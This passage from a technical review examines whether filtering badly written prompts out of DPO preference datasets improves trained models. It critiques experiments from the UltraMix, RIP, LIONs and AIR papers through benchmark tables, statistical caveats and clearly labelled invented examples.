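Even on a fully comparable scale, higher scores for chosen responses would not show a larger reward gap, and DPO learns from the difference between two responses. Djuhera and colleagues found that the scores of rejected responses also rise with the prompt's rating. If a better prompt raises both scores by 2 points, the chosen response scores higher on their plot but the reward gap does not change.

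## Does removing prompts that read badly improve the trained model?

Reward scores can provide only indirect evidence that clear prompts make better training data; confirming it requires training a model. Djuhera and colleagues came close to a direct test while building UltraMix, a filtered mixture of the five preference datasets they had rated (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and Code-Preference-Pairs). They trained models with DPO on several partial versions of the mixture, including one filtered only on prompt quality.

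### Filtering on rated quality alone

The quality-only version keeps the prompts that a model judge rated "good" or "excellent". Djuhera and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B the same supervised fine-tuning, then trained both on this version with DPO, keeping each model's DPO settings the same across datasets. The scores below are averages over 14 tests: the 12 from the Open LLM Leaderboard and two coding tests, HumanEval and HumanEval+.

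| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model before DPO) | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| TuluDPO, unfiltered | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| Five datasets, quality filter only | 53.29 | 58.18 |
| Five datasets, order check only | 51.74 | 57.77 |
| Five datasets, quality filter and task rebalancing | 52.86 | 58.79 |
| Five datasets, full UltraMix recipe | 56.04 | 62.05 |

With the quality filter alone, both models did slightly worse than with unfiltered TuluDPO, by 0.67 points on Llama and 1.38 on Qwen. Most of the loss was in mathematics and code. Llama's scores on the four tests of those skills fell by an average of 2.8 points, while its scores on the other ten rose by 0.2. Qwen's scores fell by 4.1 points on the four and 0.3 on the other ten. Both models also scored slightly lower on IFEval, even though clearer prompts might be expected to help most with that test, which checks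 whether a model obeys exact instructions such as a word limit.

These results don't show that the filter did harm, because the baseline is a different pool of data. TuluDPO was the best of the five datasets. Llama scored between 50.16 and 52.09 when trained on each of the other four unfiltered, so mixing them with TuluDPO may lower the result even without filtering. The proper baseline would be all five datasets pooled without a filter, but Djuhera and colleagues don't report that run.

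The results with only the order check suggest that pooling the datasets lowers Qwen's score. When Djuhera and colleagues applied the order check to each of the five datasets separately and trained Qwen on each result, the scores ranged from 58.56 to 60.48. When they applied it to the pooled data, Qwen scored 57.77. The datasets may repeat one another's prompts too often, or the mixture may contain too much code. Whatever the reason, pooling may well have lowered the score of the quality-only version too.

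The quality-only version may not be smaller than TuluDPO. Djuhera and colleagues don't give its size, but the judge rated over three-quarters of the prompts in four of the five datasets "good" or "excellent". The filter alone would therefore leave about 330,000 pairs before deduplication, compared with 272,898 in TuluDPO.

The score differences could also be due to chance. Djuhera and colleagues report one score for each combination of model and data, with no repeated runs or error bars. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a score near 65% has a standard error of almost 4 points from the choice of problems alone. Llama's 3-point drop on HumanEval amounts to about five problems. HumanEval+ uses the same problems with stricter checks, so luck on a few problems counts twice in the average.

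The same table also favours the filter in one comparison. Both models did better with the quality-only version than with the version that had only the order check, by 1.55 and 0.41 points, and the two versions draw on the same five datasets. Djuhera and colleagues conclude that the order check matters but isn't the main factor, and that no single step is enough. Without a result for the unfiltered pool, though, we can't tell whether the quality filter helped or the order check hurt.

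### The order check

The order check keeps a pair only if an independent reward model also scores the preferred response higher. It does not test how the prompt is worded. Djuhera and colleagues used FsfairX as the reward model. In TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, 20–30% of pairs fail. Fewer fail in Code-Preference-Pairs, probably because a planted bug is easier to recognise than a slightly less helpful paragraph.

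A failed check doesn't prove that the label is wrong. FsfairX makes mistakes, and when two responses are nearly equal its verdict is close to a coin toss. Suppose that 85% of a dataset's labels are right, that FsfairX picks the better response 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. They then agree on this share of pairs:

0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.71

So 29% of the pairs fail the check, which is within the range that Djuhera and colleagues found. The label is right for 96% (0.68 / 0.71) of the pairs that pass and 59% (0.17 / 0.29) of those that fail. In this example, the check discards more right labels than wrong ones but still cuts the error rate from 15% to 4%.

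This check relies heavily on the assumption that the reward model's errors are independent of the original judge's. If both score long responses too highly, they will agree on many wrong labels, and the check will keep them. FsfairX's training data also includes UltraFeedback, so the model isn't fully independent of that dataset or of TuluDPO, which contains much of UltraFeedback.

For the order check, Djuhera and colleagues did run the comparison that is missing for prompt quality. They trained on each dataset with and without the check:

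| Dataset | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 54.94 | 59.56 | 60.48 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 52.85 | 58.39 | 59.04 |
| ORPO | 52.09 | 52.96 | 58.52 | 59.09 |
| HelpSteer2 | 50.44 | 51.36 | 57.02 | 58.56 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 50.62 | 58.11 | 58.82 |

All ten averages rose, by a mean of 0.9 points, although the models had less data to learn from. These are also single runs, and the ten results aren't independent because TuluDPO and UltraFeedback overlap, but they are unlikely to have all risen by chance. The check also raised both leaderboard averages for both models on the newer HelpSteer3, by 0.3 to 0.5 points.

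This is much better evidence than there is for the quality filter, but it isn't evidence against vague prompts in particular. A clear question can fail the check because it was labeled carelessly, and a vague request passes whenever the two judges happen to agree.

### Building UltraMix step by step

The full recipe combines both filters with several other steps.

1. Keep a pair only if its prompt is rated "good" or "excellent", its difficulty is above "very easy", and it passes the order check.
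2. Within each dataset, drop the pairs whose chosen response has a reward score in the bottom quarter. For Code-Preference-Pairs, keep only the top fifth, so that code doesn't dominate the mixture.
3. Where several pairs have the same prompt, keep the one whose chosen response scores highest. This leaves 170,000 pairs.
4. Put back 17,000 pairs, mainly to strengthen mathematics and code, which makes 187,000.
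5. Put back 3,000 pairs on information seeking and reasoning, including some with prompts rated only "average", which makes 190,000.

The second step also partly filters prompts. FsfairX tends to give higher scores to responses to well-rated and difficult prompts, so requiring a minimum score for the chosen response will remove easy and badly written prompts more often than others.

Djuhera and colleagues trained eight models on each version: the Llama and Qwen models above and six other open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

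| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Average gain over TuluDPO, eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170,000 pairs | 54.16 | 60.48 | +0.24 |
| 187,000 pairs | 55.36 | 61.62 | +1.27 |
| 190,000 pairs | 56.04 | 62.05 | +1.64 |

The final version beat TuluDPO on all eight models with 30% less data, but this doesn't show that the prompt filter was responsible. The strictest version, in which every prompt is rated "good" or better, gained only a quarter of a point on average and lost to TuluDPO on two models. Most of the improvement came when Djuhera and colleagues put back pairs they had removed.

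Even the strictest version's small gain seems to come from the order check. TuluDPO with the order check alone scored 54.94 on Llama and 60.48 on Qwen, beating the 170,000-pair version on one model and tying with it on the other. Scores on individual tests also support this explanation. On Llama, the strictest version outscored TuluDPO because of two tests: TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose by 4.7 points, and BBH, a set of reasoning problems, rose by 4.2. Scores on the other twelve tests fell by half a point on average. The order check alone raised TruthfulQA by 4.5 points and BBH by 3.5, while the quality-only version raised them by 1.7 and 0.4.

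Djuhera and colleagues claim that the steps work in combination, so good prompts may matter only once the labels are reliable. The version with the quality filter and task rebalancing but no order check scored more than 3 points below the full recipe on both models, which supports part of this claim. But the paper doesn't report a run with every step except the quality filter, which would show whether prompt ratings contribute anything once the other steps are in place.

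### What returned to the mixture

Djuhera and colleagues restored pairs because the strictest version was weak on code and IFEval. They attributed this to the loss of information-seeking and reasoning prompts, but their figures for that loss conflict. One table puts information seeking at 48.6% of TuluDPO, reasoning at 19.0% and mathematics at 5.3%. An appendix gives 38.3%, 9.1% and 16.7% for the same dataset. In the strictest version, information seeking falls by 20 percentage points by the first set of figures and by 7 by the second. The smaller loss is more likely to be correct, because the appendix covers all twelve categories into which the model judge sorted the prompts by task, its shares add up to 100%, and it matches the description in the paper's text.

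It is also unclear what the first 17,000 restored pairs contained. The main text describes them as mathematics and code, while the appendix describes them as more high-scoring pairs from all five datasets. Based on the shares in the appendix, mathematics and code account for about 7,000 of the increase. Since restoring these pairs brought the largest gain, the simplest explanation may be that the earlier thresholds had removed useful data of many kinds.

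In the last step, Djuhera and colleagues relaxed the quality requirement and added 3,000 pairs, and the average score rose for all eight models, by between 0.2 and 0.7 points. The added pairs also came from two selected subjects, and their chosen responses had reward scores above the 70th percentile, so the gain doesn't show that prompts rated "average" are good for a model. To isolate the effect of the rating, one would have to add 3,000 pairs with the same subjects and similar scores but better-rated prompts, and compare the results.

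It is also unclear how many of the added prompts were rated "average". The algorithm, as written, adds such prompts only when no better-rated candidates are left.

Far more than 3,000 pairs seem to have changed. According to the paper's breakdown by source, UltraFeedback supplied 9.20% of the 187,000-pair version, or about 17,200 pairs, and 4.42% of the final version, or about 8,400. TuluDPO's contribution grew from about 142,400 pairs to 154,100. Some of these changes could be the same prompt with a different pair of responses, since the two datasets overlap. Still, a step that was supposed to add 3,000 pairs also removed nearly 9,000, so it can't be used to measure the value of average prompts.

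The step does show that the best mixture Djuhera and colleagues found was not the one with the strictest standard for prompts.

A filter that leaves scores unchanged might still be useful if it reduced the compute needed for training. Training Llama on UltraMix took 7.4 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP here is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), compared with 10.4 for TuluDPO. But rating the prompts also takes compute. At the usual two operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, the 3 exaFLOPs saved would let a 70-billion-parameter judge process about 21 million tokens. That is fewer than 50 for each pair in the five datasets, which is hardly enough for the prompt, let alone the judge's instructions. Filtering therefore saves compute overall only if people reuse the ratings, which they can because Djuhera and colleagues published them.

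### Judges and tags on WildChat

TuluDPO had already been through a lot of selection when Djuhera and colleagues filtered it. A raw log of chatbot conversations should contain more bad prompts for a filter to remove. Yu and colleagues tested several filters on 20,000 prompts from one such log, WildChat. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct once on all the prompts and once on the prompts each filter kept. Since every filter started from the same pool, the unfiltered run is a fair baseline.

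Two of the filters used Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct to judge prompts. One labeled each prompt useful or not useful, and the other scored it from 0 to 5. Yu and colleagues sampled five judgments per prompt, averaged them, and tried several cutoffs.

Two other filters used InsTag, a model that Lu and colleagues introduced in 2023 to tag prompts by subject and user intention. The complexity filter keeps the prompts with the most tags, on the theory that more tags indicate a more complex request. The diversity filter goes through the prompts and skips any whose tags are already in the collection. Neither filter measures clarity, so "Fix my code and make it faster and also write docs" might earn several tags even if the user included no code.

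The AlpacaEval 2 column gives the length-controlled win rate.

| Filter | Prompts kept | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Judge, useful or not | 4,299 | 45.5 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
| Judge, 0 to 5 | 15,963 | 47.4 | 40.7 | 45.2 |
| InsTag complexity | 10,000 | 46.3 | 39.0 | 42.4 |
| InsTag diversity | 9,952 | 40.1 | 40.4 | 43.4 |
| None, with a less extreme rejected response | 20,000 | 48.2 | 40.7 | 44.5 |

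All four text-based filters lowered scores on AlpacaEval 2 and raised them on the other two benchmarks. Yu and colleagues call the judge's gains marginal, which is fair compared with the gains from their own response-based filter. But the 3.7-point rise on WildBench is larger than any gain Djuhera and colleagues got from the quality filter.

The judge with the 0-to-5 scale comes closest to the ordinary idea of removing bad prompts. It discarded 20% of the prompts, and in a separate check two strong models agreed that 22.9% of the WildChat prompts were low quality. The other judge discarded nearly 80%, so it must have removed many readable ones. Its model still improved on two benchmarks, which is notable because training on less data usually hurts performance. In Yu and colleagues' validation runs, performance kept improving as unfiltered prompts were added, up to about 20,000.

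Some of the gains could be noise. On Arena-Hard, the 95% confidence interval is 35.9 to 40.1 for the unfiltered model and 40.6 to 43.7 for the model trained on prompts filtered by the judge that chose between useful and not useful, so those two don't overlap. The intervals for the other three filters overlap with the unfiltered model's. None of these intervals accounts for variation between training runs.

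Longer responses don't explain the clearest gain, since the model that achieved it averaged 597 tokens per response on Arena-Hard, against 622 for the model trained without filtering. Length might have helped the model whose prompts were filtered by the 0-to-5 judge, since its responses averaged 701 tokens. On AlpacaEval 2, that model's win rate rose from 45.9 to 47.4 before the correction for length but fell after it.

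The results may differ between benchmarks because the filters favour demanding prompts like those in Arena-Hard and WildBench. WildBench's prompts come from WildChat itself, while AlpacaEval 2 draws on five collections of more ordinary prompts.

The last row of the table fits this explanation poorly. In that run, Yu and colleagues removed no prompts and changed only the rejected response in each pair, using the one a quarter of the way up the ranking of 64 responses instead of the lowest-scoring one. Scores rose 2.8 points on Arena-Hard and 3.0 on WildBench, with almost no loss on AlpacaEval 2. These results are about the same as those from using the judge with the 0-to-5 scale.

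So the same pattern can arise with every badly written prompt still in the data. The worst of 64 responses is often an outlier, such as a refusal or a few words of nonsense, and a model may learn little from comparing a better response with it. A prompt like "continue" with nothing to continue probably produces more of these outliers than a clear question does. If so, using a judge to remove such prompts is partly an indirect and expensive way to improve the rejected responses. The benchmark scores can't confirm this, but they do show that these gains after filtering aren't enough to establish that the prompts were the problem.

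On HelpSteer2, which has human ratings, Yu and colleagues used the judge's filter to keep 5,376 of 10,161 prompts. AlpacaEval 2 rose from 25.2 to 27.8, Arena-Hard from 26.8 to 29.5, and WildBench from 37.1 to 37.2. The Arena-Hard intervals overlap and the WildBench gain is negligible, but the model got no worse on any benchmark with nearly half the data removed. HelpSteer2 also has more poorly rated prompts than the other datasets Djuhera and colleagues examined, with about 35% at "average" or below, so one would expect this kind of filter to help there.

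### Quantity against quality

Every filter discards data, and an older experiment suggests that this can substantially hurt the trained model. In *LIONs*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024), a separate team at Columbia University, pooled six kinds of preference data into 264,000 pairs. They trained Gemma-2b, a small model from Google, on sets of 10,000 pairs selected by four published filters and one of their own. For comparison, they trained it on random samples of 10,000 and 100,000 pairs.

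The larger random sample beat all five filters on both benchmarks. Only the team's own filter was competitive with a random sample of 10,000 on both. It dropped pairs whose two responses scored less than 2 points apart on a ten-point scale, then, at each remaining gap size, kept the pairs with the best chosen responses.

The model scored higher when trained on more randomly sampled pairs. Its average on the Open LLM Leaderboard rose from 54.67 before DPO to 55.31 with 10,000 pairs and 55.96 with 100,000. On a version of Arena-Hard with a weaker opponent, so that a small model could sometimes win, the corresponding scores were 8.8, 12.7 and 14.9. More training on the small sample didn't close the gap. In a separate series of runs, the best Arena-Hard score with 10,000 pairs was 13.2, and by then the model's loss on held-out pairs had doubled, a sign that it was memorising its training data.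 With 100,000 pairs and less than twice the computing, the score was 14.8.

The five filters selected data by response length, response quality, the gap between responses, or prompt variety. None selected prompts for clarity, so the experiment is weak evidence about badly written prompts. The test was also severe, because each filter kept only 4% of the pool and was compared with a random 38%. A filter that removes the worst fifth of a dataset discards much less data. The HelpSteer2 result also shows that halving a small dataset doesn't necessarily make the trained model worse, at least when many of the prompts are poor.

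Yu, Wu and colleagues take their result as evidence for quantity and diversity, but they had already selected strongly for quality. They trained a model on up to 10,000 pairs from each of twelve datasets and kept the six that produced the best scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. The random 100,000 came from those six. Their result therefore favours more data from sources chosen by the scores of models trained on them, rather than by how well their prompts read.

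## Does judging prompts by the responses they draw work better?

On WildChat, text-based filters raised scores on two benchmarks but lowered them on AlpacaEval 2. Yu and colleagues ran those tests to compare such filters with their own method, Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), which ignores a prompt's wording. RIP has a model answer each prompt many times and discards the prompt if the worst response is too poor. Models trained on the remaining prompts scored higher on all three benchmarks. Yu and colleagues attribute the gains to the removal of low-quality prompts, but their evidence for this explanation is weaker than their evidence for the gains themselves.

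### How RIP selects prompts

RIP starts from two hypotheses. A poor prompt should draw poor responses, because the model has to guess what the user wants. The responses should also vary more in quality, because the guesses differ. To apply these ideas, Yu and colleagues used pairs made, as described earlier, from the best and worst of up to 64 responses, with a reward model called ArmoRM as the scorer. RIP keeps the prompt only if the pair passes three tests:

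- The rejected response has a high score.
- The rejected response is long.
- The reward gap is small.

The length test is based on earlier findings that models trained on longer responses, including longer rejected ones, tend to perform better. On WildChat, the best thresholds were the medians of the three measures: a score of at least 0.126, a length of at least 1,878 (probably characters), and a gap of at most 0.042. One appendix table lists the gap threshold as a minimum, but the text and the validation results both favour small gaps.

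This example uses three invented prompts. The first asks how a heat pump warms a house in winter, for a homeowner choosing between a heat pump and a gas boiler. The second is four lines of dialogue between two lighthouse keepers, with no request. The third is "What year did the Suez Canal open?" The scores below are also invented, but use ArmoRM's scale.

| Prompt | Best score | Worst score | Reward gap | Length of worst response | Result |
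|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat pump | 0.175 | 0.140 | 0.035 | 2,300 | Kept |
| Lighthouse dialogue | 0.150 | 0.070 | 0.080 | 240 | Discarded, fails all three tests |
| Suez Canal | 0.165 | 0.150 | 0.015 | 60 | Discarded, too short |

The lighthouse dialogue is the kind of prompt RIP is meant to remove. Some responses continue the scene, others summarise it, and the worst is a two-sentence request for clarification. The canal question is clear, and all 64 responses give the right year, 1869, but RIP still discards it because such short answers fall below its 1,878-character minimum.

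RIP can also miss underspecified prompts, because it is designed to detect prompts that make a model fail, and a prompt can leave the better response to taste without making any model fail. The request for an email about a late delivery, which left the tone open, would probably draw 64 competent emails with similar high scores, so it would pass, length aside. Yet annotators split 58 to 42 on this prompt, and the small reward gap that counts in its favour is partly a result of that disagreement.

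### The gains

Yu and colleagues also tested three other response-based filters. The perplexity filter keeps prompts whose chosen response is hard for the model to predict. Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD) keeps prompts that do little to help the model predict the chosen response. The word-overlap filter keeps prompts whose two responses share many words. As in the earlier WildChat table, all models are Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled.

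| Filter | Prompts kept | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Text-based judge, 0 to 5 | 15,963 | 47.4 | 40.7 | 45.2 |
| Perplexity | 14,851 | 45.6 | 40.8 | 43.4 |
| IFD | 9,902 | 47.6 | 32.2 | 42.2 |
| Word overlap | 9,904 | 49.0 | 42.6 | 43.7 |
| RIP without the gap test | 6,762 | 57.1 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| RIP | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |

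RIP discarded 77% of the prompts and raised scores by 9.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, 5.2 on Arena-Hard and 4.1 on WildBench. The paper's abstract gives these gains as 9.4%, 8.7% and 9.9%. The AlpacaEval 2 figure is the difference in points and the WildBench figure is 4.1 as a percentage of 41.5, but the Arena-Hard figure matches neither calculation.

Word overlap and RIP, which use both the chosen and rejected responses, were the only filters to improve all three scores. Perplexity and IFD, which use only the chosen response, did no better overall than the text-based judge, and IFD lowered the Arena-Hard score by 5.7 points.

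RIP's advantage over the text-based judge is mostly on AlpacaEval 2, where it leads by 10.4 points. It leads by only 0.4 on WildBench, where the judge is slightly ahead on mathematics and data questions, 37.1 to 36.6. On Arena-Hard, RIP's 95% confidence interval, 41.6 to 44.9, overlaps with that of the judge that rated prompts only as useful or not, though not with the unfiltered model's. Longer responses don't explain the large gain on AlpacaEval 2, because RIP's model wrote slightly shorter ones than the unfiltered model and the score corrects for length.

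More filtered data helped only slightly. When Yu and colleagues filtered a larger pool to get 20,000 prompts, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 57.8 to 58.5.

RIP also helped in four other settings. Each cell shows the result without and then with the filter.

| Model and data | Prompts | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, WildChat, model judge scores responses | 16,837 → 5,999 | 40.1 → 44.3 | 41.1 → 42.5 | 42.5 → 43.9 |
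| 8B, HelpSteer2, people score responses | 10,161 → 5,081 | 25.2 → 34.6 | 26.8 → 35.0 | 37.1 → 39.5 |
| 70B, WildChat | 40,000 → 17,725 | 54.3 → 67.7 | 70.5 → 82.9 | 55.3 → 58.8 |
| 70B, WildChat, 8B model does the filtering | 40,000 → 18,184 | 54.3 → 64.5 | 70.5 → 76.7 | 55.3 → 58.6 |

For the 70B model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Yu and colleagues used 32 responses per prompt. They reused the filtering thresholds from the 8B model, so the 70B model's gains can't come from tuning the filter to it. The abstract reports that its Arena-Hard score rose from 67.5 to 82.9, but 67.5 is the score before any preference training. DPO on unfiltered prompts raised it to 70.5.

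RIP beat the text-based judge by 6.8, 5.5 and 2.3 points on HelpSteer2, where that judge had helped a little. All 15 scores rose with RIP, often by several points, a much more consistent record than any text-based filter has. But all three benchmarks rely on model judges, so the results are little evidence of how RIP would affect scores on tests with right and wrong answers, which Djuhera and colleagues used for UltraMix.

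### What RIP removes

To check whether RIP removes bad prompts, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct rate the prompts without seeing any responses. Both models gave one of the two worst ratings to 22.9% of the unfiltered prompts and 8.9% of the prompts RIP kept.

This is a real reduction, but RIP discards so much that it also removes most of the acceptable prompts. Applied to all 20,000 prompts, the percentages give these counts:

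| | Rated poor by both models | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Before RIP | 4,580 | 15,420 |
| After RIP | 404 | 4,134 |
| Share removed | 91% | 73% |

So at least one of the two models did not rate nearly three-quarters of the 15,462 discarded prompts as poor. Some of these prompts probably had faults too, since a manual review found that the models sometimes gave bad prompts a middling rating. Even so, RIP is far from precise at detecting bad prompts.

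Filtering with a text-based judge should capture most of the benefit of removing bad prompts. The judge with the 0-to-5 scale was used to discard the worst-rated fifth of the prompts, presumably including many of the same 4,580. This filtering achieved 3.7 of RIP's 4.1-point gain on WildBench and 2.8 of its 5.2-point gain on Arena-Hard, but none of its 9.4-point gain on AlpacaEval 2. Something other than removing bad prompts must therefore account for RIP's gain on AlpacaEval 2.

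Yu and colleagues also describe four clusters of prompts that RIP largely removed. One contains 804 passages of film script and another contains 279 passages, mostly story excerpts, with no indication of what the user wants. These are clearly poor prompts, but the other two clusters contain clear requests. One has 646 prompts asking for a very short reply to a chat message, all in the same format, and the other has 466 prompts that mostly ask for a comic story about a fictional character. The chat replies were short because the user had asked for short ones, and the stories scored badly because Llama was reluctant to write them in detail.

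These clear requests make up about half of the prompts in the four clusters. They are not a random sample of what RIP removed, but they show how a response can fail RIP's tests for reasons unrelated to the clarity of the prompt. Removing hundreds of near-copies of one request could itself help training by reducing repetition.

The reward gap is the weakest sign of a bad prompt. Filtering by the gap alone lowered the share of poor prompts only to 17.7%, while filtering by the length of the rejected response lowered it to 13.9% and filtering by that response's score lowered it to 10.4%. Yu and colleagues accept that prompts with large gaps are not necessarily low-quality. Many are technical requests such as "improve this emergency shutdown code", followed by the code. A model could reasonably respond by fixing bugs, tidying the style or adding features, and ArmoRM may score some of these responses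 much higher than others.

The gap test also adds little to the results. Without it, RIP keeps 6,762 prompts and scores 57.1, 42.3 and 45.5. Adding the test removes another 2,224 prompts and raises those scores by 0.7, 0.8 and 0.1 points.

### Good prompts or good pairs?

Removing a prompt also removes its preference pair, so RIP might help by discarding bad pairs that belong to acceptable prompts. Yu and colleagues tested this with the run described earlier, which kept every prompt but took the rejected response from a quarter of the way up the ranking. This gave about half of RIP's gain on Arena-Hard and three-quarters on WildBench, but none on AlpacaEval 2. They conclude that a low rejected score or a large gap is better understood as a sign of a bad prompt than of a bad pairing.

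The control is too weak to establish this. It changes the rank of the rejected response but doesn't ensure that the response is any good. For the lighthouse dialogue, even the response a quarter of the way up might be a few confused lines with a score of 0.09. A stricter control would take the prompts RIP discarded, choose a rejected response that meets RIP's thresholds from each prompt's 64 responses, and train on the new pairs. If the resulting model did as well as one trained on RIP's selection, the discarded prompts would have been fine.

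A second comparison roughly indicates how much each explanation contributes. Yu and colleagues measured progress during development by ArmoRM's average score for the trained model's responses to 470 held-out prompts. When the worst response was the rejected one, keeping only prompts with high rejected scores raised this average by 0.0049, compared with 0.0026 for the same kind of filter with the less extreme rejected response. About half of the benefit remained, then, when the pairing avoided the worst responses. This split is only approximate because the differences are small and come from single runs.

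The success of the word-overlap filter suggests that filtering helps by selecting better response pairs. The filter doesn't use reward scores to choose prompts, yet training on the data it kept gave an Arena-Hard score within half a point of RIP's. Two responses that share many words tend to differ in a few specific ways, which may be easier to learn from than the difference between a full answer and a refusal.

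The best evidence that the prompts themselves matter comes from the 70B model. When Yu and colleagues used the 8B model to filter its prompts, the 70B model kept 76% of the gain from RIP on AlpacaEval 2, 50% on Arena-Hard and 94% on WildBench. The description implies that the 70B model still trained on its own responses, so the filter selected prompts without using the response pairs in the training data. Something about the prompts must therefore carry over from one model to another. That could be clarity or the length of response a prompt calls for, since a question about a date, for example, gets a short answer from a model of any size.

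### Length and the reward model

The HelpSteer2 results are a reason to be especially suspicious of length. The best version of RIP there used only one test, which kept a pair if its rejected response was at least 1,303 characters long (if that is the unit). Half of the pairs passed. The human ratings mattered only for deciding which response in each pair was the rejected one.

On the validation set for HelpSteer2, this test raised ArmoRM's average score from 0.1458 to 0.1513. Filtering by the rejected response's human rating reached only 0.1480 at the best threshold, and keeping only the quarter of pairs with the shortest chosen responses reached 0.1484. Both length filters favour pairs in which the chosen response is less likely to have won by being longer. If annotators tend to prefer longer responses, such pairs may teach the model more about substance. That benefit would come from better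 pairs and have little to do with the clarity of the prompts.

In the main WildChat experiment, ArmoRM also does three jobs. It selects the best and worst responses, provides the scores for two of RIP's three tests, and grades the validation responses that Yu and colleagues used to choose thresholds and decide when to stop training. An error in its scoring can therefore affect every stage. If ArmoRM scored all brief replies too low, RIP would discard the prompts that call for them, the trained model would write fewer of them, and the validation score would go up.

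The final benchmarks use other judges, so the reported gains don't just reflect ArmoRM's own preferences. But the gains shrank to 4.2, 1.4 and 1.4 points when Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct scored the training responses in place of ArmoRM. Without filtering, the model trained on Llama's pairs scored 41.1 on Arena-Hard, compared with 37.9 for the model trained on ArmoRM's pairs. Part of RIP's benefit may therefore come from compensating for weaknesses in how ArmoRM chose the pairs.

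Another problem is that the threshold for the rejected response's score compares scores across prompts, which may not be valid, as explained earlier. The reward gap avoids this problem but is the least useful of the three tests.

### Agreement across models

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, used a similar idea but measured variation between models rather than between one model's attempts. They collected five responses to each prompt from a varied pool of open models, had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct score each one from 0 to 9, and calculated the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For example, scores of 7, 8, 7, 6 and 7 have a variance of 0.4, while 8, 8, 7, 3 and 2 have a variance of 6.6. They called a variance of up to 1.5 low and anything above 3 high.

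They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on each group of prompts. Low-variance prompts gave the best results, leading by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard.

He and colleagues also compared this filter with a text-based one. They call the text-based filter InsTag, but its instructions to the judges are Magpie's five-grade scale for clarity, specificity and coherence, almost word for word, so the comparison is more relevant to prompt quality than the name suggests. The filter kept only prompts that received the top grade from two judges, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Models trained on low-variance prompts still did better, by an average of 2.2 points. This is direct evidence that a response-based filter can beat a strict filter for clear wording, although the text-based filter might have done better if it had kept "good" prompts as well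 as "excellent" ones.

Low variance also limits the reward gap. On a scale of whole numbers, five scores with a variance of at most 1.5 can't be more than 3 points apart. The filter therefore excludes any pair of those responses with a gap of 4 or more, so the first experiment can't separate the effect of good prompts from that of moderate pairs any better than RIP's can.

A later experiment comes closer to separating them. He and colleagues built a dataset of 14,000 pairs in stages, changing one thing at a time and keeping the size constant. In the final stage, after already requiring moderate gaps and high scores for the chosen responses, they switched to low-variance prompts. The average over five benchmarks rose from 44.61 to 45.68. This suggests that prompt choice matters even when the pairs meet a fixed standard.

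The increase was uneven, however. Scores rose by 2.1 points on Arena-Hard and 1.2 on WildBench, but by only 0.3 on Eurus, a suite of reasoning, coding and mathematics tests, and they fell by 0.1 on LiveBench, which has objective answers. As with RIP, the benefit appears mainly when a model judges the responses. He and colleagues report consistent results with UltraFeedback's prompts and with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the scorer, so the findings are less likely to be peculiar to one dataset.

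Variance between models is also an imperfect measure of prompt quality, because the models in the pool differ greatly in ability. Phi-3-mini's responses averaged 3.59 points, while most of the others averaged between 6 and 7. If four models score 6.9 and Phi-3-mini scores 3.59, the variance is 1.75, already above the limit. The same prompt could therefore pass or fail depending on which five models answered it. A low-quality prompt could also pass, because the variance is zero if every model scores 2.

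He and colleagues explain their result differently from Yu and colleagues, arguing that low variance forces the model to learn subtle distinctions between competent responses instead of obvious errors. On this account, a high-variance prompt may be good and still make poor training data.

### Do clear prompts widen the reward gap or narrow it?

The RIP and UltraMix papers seem to disagree about the reward gap. Yu and colleagues hypothesise that poor prompts lead to larger gaps. Djuhera and colleagues claim that better prompts lead to larger gaps, because a clear request makes it more obvious which response is better. Their plot of prompt quality shows only the chosen response's score, so the claim lacks direct support, but it is plausible.

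Both could be right, because the two papers obtain their pairs differently. In RIP, ArmoRM scores every response and the highest-scoring one is chosen, so the gap is never negative and measures the full spread of scores across up to 64 responses. In the datasets that Djuhera and colleagues analysed, the two responses in a pair often came from different models, and a person or another model usually decided which was better. FsfairX scored them afterwards, and the gap is negative when it gives the rejected response the higher score.

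A vague prompt can therefore increase the spread of the scores while lowering the average gap. In the invented example below, two responses to the vague prompt differ more in score than two responses to the clear one, but the higher-scoring response is less likely to be labelled as better. The last row assumes that scores follow a bell curve, where the range of 64 scores is about four times the average difference between two.

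| | Clear prompt | Vague prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between two responses' scores | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Labels that favour the higher-scoring response | 85% | 60% |
| Average reward gap in a labelled pair | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Average reward gap between best and worst of 64 | 4.2 | 6.2 |

The labelled gap is 1.0 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.7 for the clear prompt and 1.5 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.3 for the vague one. So the clear prompt has the larger gap when two responses come with an independent label, but the order reverses when the same reward model picks the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

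Rare failures increase the contrast. If a model misunderstands a prompt 5% of the time, about 10% of two-response samples contain a misunderstanding, compared with about 96% of 64-response samples. Using the worst of 64 as the rejected response therefore almost guarantees that the rejected response shows the failure.

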